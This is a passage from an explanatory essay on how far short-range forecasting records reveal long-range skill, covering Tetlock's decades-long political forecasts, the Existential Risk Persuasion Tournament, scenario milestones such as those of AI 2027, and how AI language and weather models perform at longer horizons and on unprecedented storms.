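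Suppose she thinks that a forecaster with short-range skill has a 50% chance of also having long-range skill, and that one without it has a 10% chance. If she starts out 10% confident that the chatbot has short-range skill, her confidence that it has long-range skill is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14%. A record with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises her confidence in its short-range skill to 92%, but her confidence in its long-range skill only to 47%. No number of good short-range forecasts could raise that above 50%. To become more confident than that, she needs evidence about how often the two skills go together.

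Distant questions aren't always harder than near ones. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but anyone can predict that July there will be warmer than January. So a forecaster with a poor short-range record may still be good at long-range questions.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

The obvious way to study long-range skill is to score forecasts that people made decades ago. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that relies on long-range forecasts to make grants, tried this, and its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why it learned so little. Some old forecasts are clear enough to score. One from 1980 predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But another, from 1964, predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate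 they had to be to count as reliable.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers working for the foundation found two sources of city populations, but neither had figures for 2000, so they had to guess.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used words like "likely", so nobody can work out whether they were well calibrated. Their forecasts rarely had a baseline to show whether a correct one had been difficult. The forecasters may not have tried very hard. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, the people who ran or paid for the best-known long-range studies never went back to check the results.

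The foundation had found no study that avoided all these problems and covered a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest. Since the 1980s he had been asking people for probabilities on precise questions, and most of his 25-year forecasts would come due by 2022.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasts covered two slow-changing subjects: which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and test a weapon, and which countries' borders would change. The forecasters gave a probability for each country over 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, and 34 people answered both kinds in 1997. Some were experts on the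 subject, and the others were well-educated people from other fields.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the change happened within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Experts' average Brier score, all horizons | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts forecast more accurately than the others. Over 10 and 25 years they also easily beat two baselines, one that always predicted no change and one that always used the true overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. When the experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't simply predicting trouble everywhere. This is evidence against some sceptics' view that forecasting world politics decades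 ahead is impossible.

The experts had no advantage at any horizon on questions about borders, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast as on questions about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls more slowly for forecasters who do well early on. If that is generally true, the workshop owner can learn something about a 25-year forecast from a five-year record.

However, the suggestion rests on comparing only two subjects, and borders changed more often than nuclear status did. A forecaster who knew only the correct overall frequency would have scored 0.105 on the 25-year nuclear questions and 0.174 on the 25-year border questions. Some of the faster growth in errors therefore has nothing to do with expertise. The experts' success on nuclear weapons also depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which count twice because people answered questions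 about them in both years. To test how fragile the result was, Tetlock and his co-authors rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, and the experts kept their lead. They concede that they chose easy questions and that the period was calm.

To look further ahead, they fitted a curve to the scores and extended it:

Brier score after *t* years = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*α*)^(−*β*)]

The constants *α* and *β* control when and how quickly accuracy falls. The nuclear experts scored about 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25. A curve through those two points reaches about 0.11 after 100 years, still much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The border forecasters' curve reaches 0.25 soon after 50 years. These projections are rough, because the formula makes every forecaster's score eventually rise towards 1, which means being certain and wrong every time. A sensible forecaster who has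 run out of knowledge can avoid that by quoting the overall frequency.

The forecasters faced a similar problem when they stretched their own short-range estimates. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its chance over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the risk stays the same throughout, a 10% chance in five years becomes a 41% chance in 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this formula implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. But anyone who uses the formula is assuming that the causes won't change.

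In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Nuclear experts | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the experts have the better scores so far. Those scores don't help a reader decide which group to trust about the next 75 years, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 2047 and 2097. The ranking would also have reversed if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The experts' Brier score for these forecasts would then have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where lower is better. As with forecasts of human extinction, people who call the disaster unlikely score better as long as it hasn't happened.

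### A tournament about the year 2100

A larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, set out to compare short-range accuracy with opinions about the distant future. Between June and October 2022, its organisers asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about risks to humanity by 2100. The participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the organisers' full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

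The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, compares the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's. It didn't beat the trend rule, and the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak.

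The most accurate people did not mostly agree about the risks by 2100. If they had, that would have been a reason to take their view more seriously. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result compares people's short-range accuracy with their opinions about 2100, and nobody knows yet how accurate those opinions are. The best short-range forecasters may or may not turn out to be the best long-range ones. Luck in the short-range scores could also hide a weak relationship between skill and belief. If luck accounted for 90% of the differences between people's scores on these 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only about 0.13. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation that large.

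The questions about AI separated the groups more clearly. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
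| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the four outcomes were independent. But language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise may explain all four outcomes. If so, the four questions provide little more evidence than one, and the ratio from any single question is between 2 and 4.

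On the climate questions, however, the superforecasters were more accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so this record doesn't show which group to believe about a third technology.

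The longest forecasts in the results extended about three years ahead, while the questions about 2100 extended 78 years ahead. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can start to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over eight.

### Dated milestones

A forecaster who describes how the distant future will come about can also say what should happen along the way. The workshop owner could ask the chatbot which events it would expect by 2028 and 2032 if automated factories are going to replace small workshops by 2051. Jeremiah's prediction of Hananiah's death also offered an early test, but these milestones are more closely connected to the main prediction because they are steps towards the outcome it describes.

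Suppose one scenario gives a milestone an 80% chance of arriving by its date, and a rival gives it 60%. If the milestone arrives on time, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, in favour of the first scenario. If it doesn't, the ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. If five independent milestones like this all arrive on time, the combined ratio is about 4.2, which would raise a 10% belief in the first scenario to about 32%.

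But even if the first scenario's probabilities are right, all five milestones will arrive only about a third of the time. Exactly four are more likely to arrive, and the ratio is then 1.33⁴ × 0.5, or about 1.6. By the method used earlier for track records, the ratio would take about 50 such milestones to reach 100 on average, and few scenarios have that many.

Milestones are also rarely independent. If a factory must be able to assemble a chair before it can assemble a wardrobe, assembling a chair makes a wardrobe more likely under both scenarios. The second ratio should use these updated probabilities. If they are 95% and 90%, the ratio is only 1.06.

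| First scenario's probability | Rival's probability | Ratio if the milestone arrives | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 9% | 1% | 9 | 0.92 |

The second row shows a common difficulty. Two scenarios about 2051 may include the same events until 2035 and then diverge. Every milestone before 2035 has a ratio of 1, so even if all of them occur, neither scenario becomes more credible than the other. People may be impressed by a scenario's successes anyway, especially if nobody has written down what the other scenario predicted.

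In the last row, which comes from the tournament, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, that will be fairly strong evidence for the experts' view of AI, but if he doesn't, that will barely support the superforecasters' view, because both groups expected it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and producing AI far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues graded its predictions for 2025. They judged that most of the predicted events were on schedule, but that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

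They deserve credit for writing predictions that could be graded, and for publishing a grade that was partly unfavourable. It would be better still if people with no stake in the scenario did the grading. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario puts 24 months after its start would take about 37 months. But the scenario's most important claim is that the pace will increase as AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and most of that acceleration comes after 2025. Someone who expected steady progress could have made similar predictions for 2025, so the grades are little help in deciding which view is right. The scenario also tells a single story without giving each step a probability, so it is hard to calculate how much a slower pace should count against it.

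### AI forecasters at longer horizons

AI forecasters have an even shorter record than the people in the tournament. Good Judgment points out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the benchmark's resolved questions tend to be short-range and about subjects with plenty of data. The longer-range questions that call for more judgment have not been resolved yet. So the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the best AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters applies mostly to the near future.

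Some tests compare horizons, and they show that the best forecaster at one horizon isn't necessarily the best at another. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) reports scores for GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, and for two models that its researchers trained for the task. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Larger trained model | 56.4 | 52.3 |
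| Smaller trained model | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

GLM-5.3 ranked last at short horizons but first at long horizons. The two trained models kept their order, so short-horizon scores correctly predicted which of them would do better at long horizons, but not how either would compare with GLM-5.3.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found a more general reversal among 28 language models, which forecast ranges of possible values instead of single numbers. Models with greater general ability tended to forecast better at the shortest horizon (correlation 0.67) but worse at a long horizon (correlation −0.42). The 95% interval for the long-horizon correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so that relationship could be very weak.

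The reason seems to be how the models handled trends. When a quantity had been growing, the more capable models raised the top of their range to follow the growth but left the bottom where it was. If the growth then stopped or reversed, the top of the range was far too high, and their scores were much worse. Trends have more time to stop or reverse over a long horizon. How much this hurts a model depends on how many trends in the test do so, and in the tournament, simply continuing the trend did at least as well as the human forecasters. The result shows that a habit that helps a forecaster in the short run can hurt it later, but it doesn't show that capable models are always worse at long range.

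Weather forecasting has much better data on accuracy at different horizons because every forecast resolves within days. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models with the leading European physics-based system on heat over land in 2022. All three produced many possible forecasts for each occasion, so their probabilities could be scored. The AI models were better at every horizon tested, but their lead in Brier score on very high temperatures shrank from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days.

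### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A forecaster's record can also mislead when something happens that is unlike anything the forecaster has learned from. Researchers can run a controlled test of this with AI weather models by removing one kind of event from the training data and checking how well the model forecasts it.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained three versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, using a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the data. They trained the first version on all the data. For the second, they removed the times when a tropical storm of about Category 3 or stronger was present anywhere, which left out a quarter of the data. To control for the smaller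 dataset, they trained the third after removing the same amount at random while keeping the strong storms.

They then tested the versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well but underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms failed. Starting from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable.

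A tester would not have found the problem in the model's ordinary record either. The model was about as accurate as the other versions on global weather and weaker tropical storms. Thousands of those forecasts would have given a tester good reason to trust it, even though it would have got the most important kind of storm wrong.

Sun and colleagues also found limited transfer between regions. They trained versions of the model without strong storms in one ocean region, such as the western Pacific, but with strong storms elsewhere. These versions could forecast some of the intense storms in the missing region. Training on very low pressures from storms outside the tropics didn't help with tropical storms, which get their energy in a different way. Transfer seems to depend on whether the model has seen the same causes at work at comparable strength, even if only elsewhere.

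Newer results are more encouraging, but they come from an easier test. Wessel and colleagues looked at temperatures above the local record for that month and time of day. Between 39% and 45% of these were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based system, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. But a statistical correction lowered the physics-based system's figure to between 9% and 16%. A temperature that breaks a local record may also have occurred somewhere else in the model's training data, just as the storm models' training data included strong storms in another ocean.

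*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Google model, which it calls FGN, forecast location better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Its training data included strong storms, so the result doesn't show that it would have forecast as well without them. FourCastNet is an older model, and Sun and colleagues expect newer models that learn in a similar way to have the same weakness, but they didn't test any.

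A language model answering a question about 2051 has no training data from a world with much more capable AI or almost no small workshops. Its training data does cover earlier changes, such as factories replacing weavers, which may help if the causes are similar. Testing talkie on the decades after its 1930 cutoff could show how well knowledge of earlier changes helps a model predict later ones. Besides counting errors, a tester should check whether talkie's probabilities move closer to the overall frequencies on questions about things absent from its training data. If they do, users get at least some warning that the model is less reliable on those questions, which FourCastNet did not give for Hurricane Lee.
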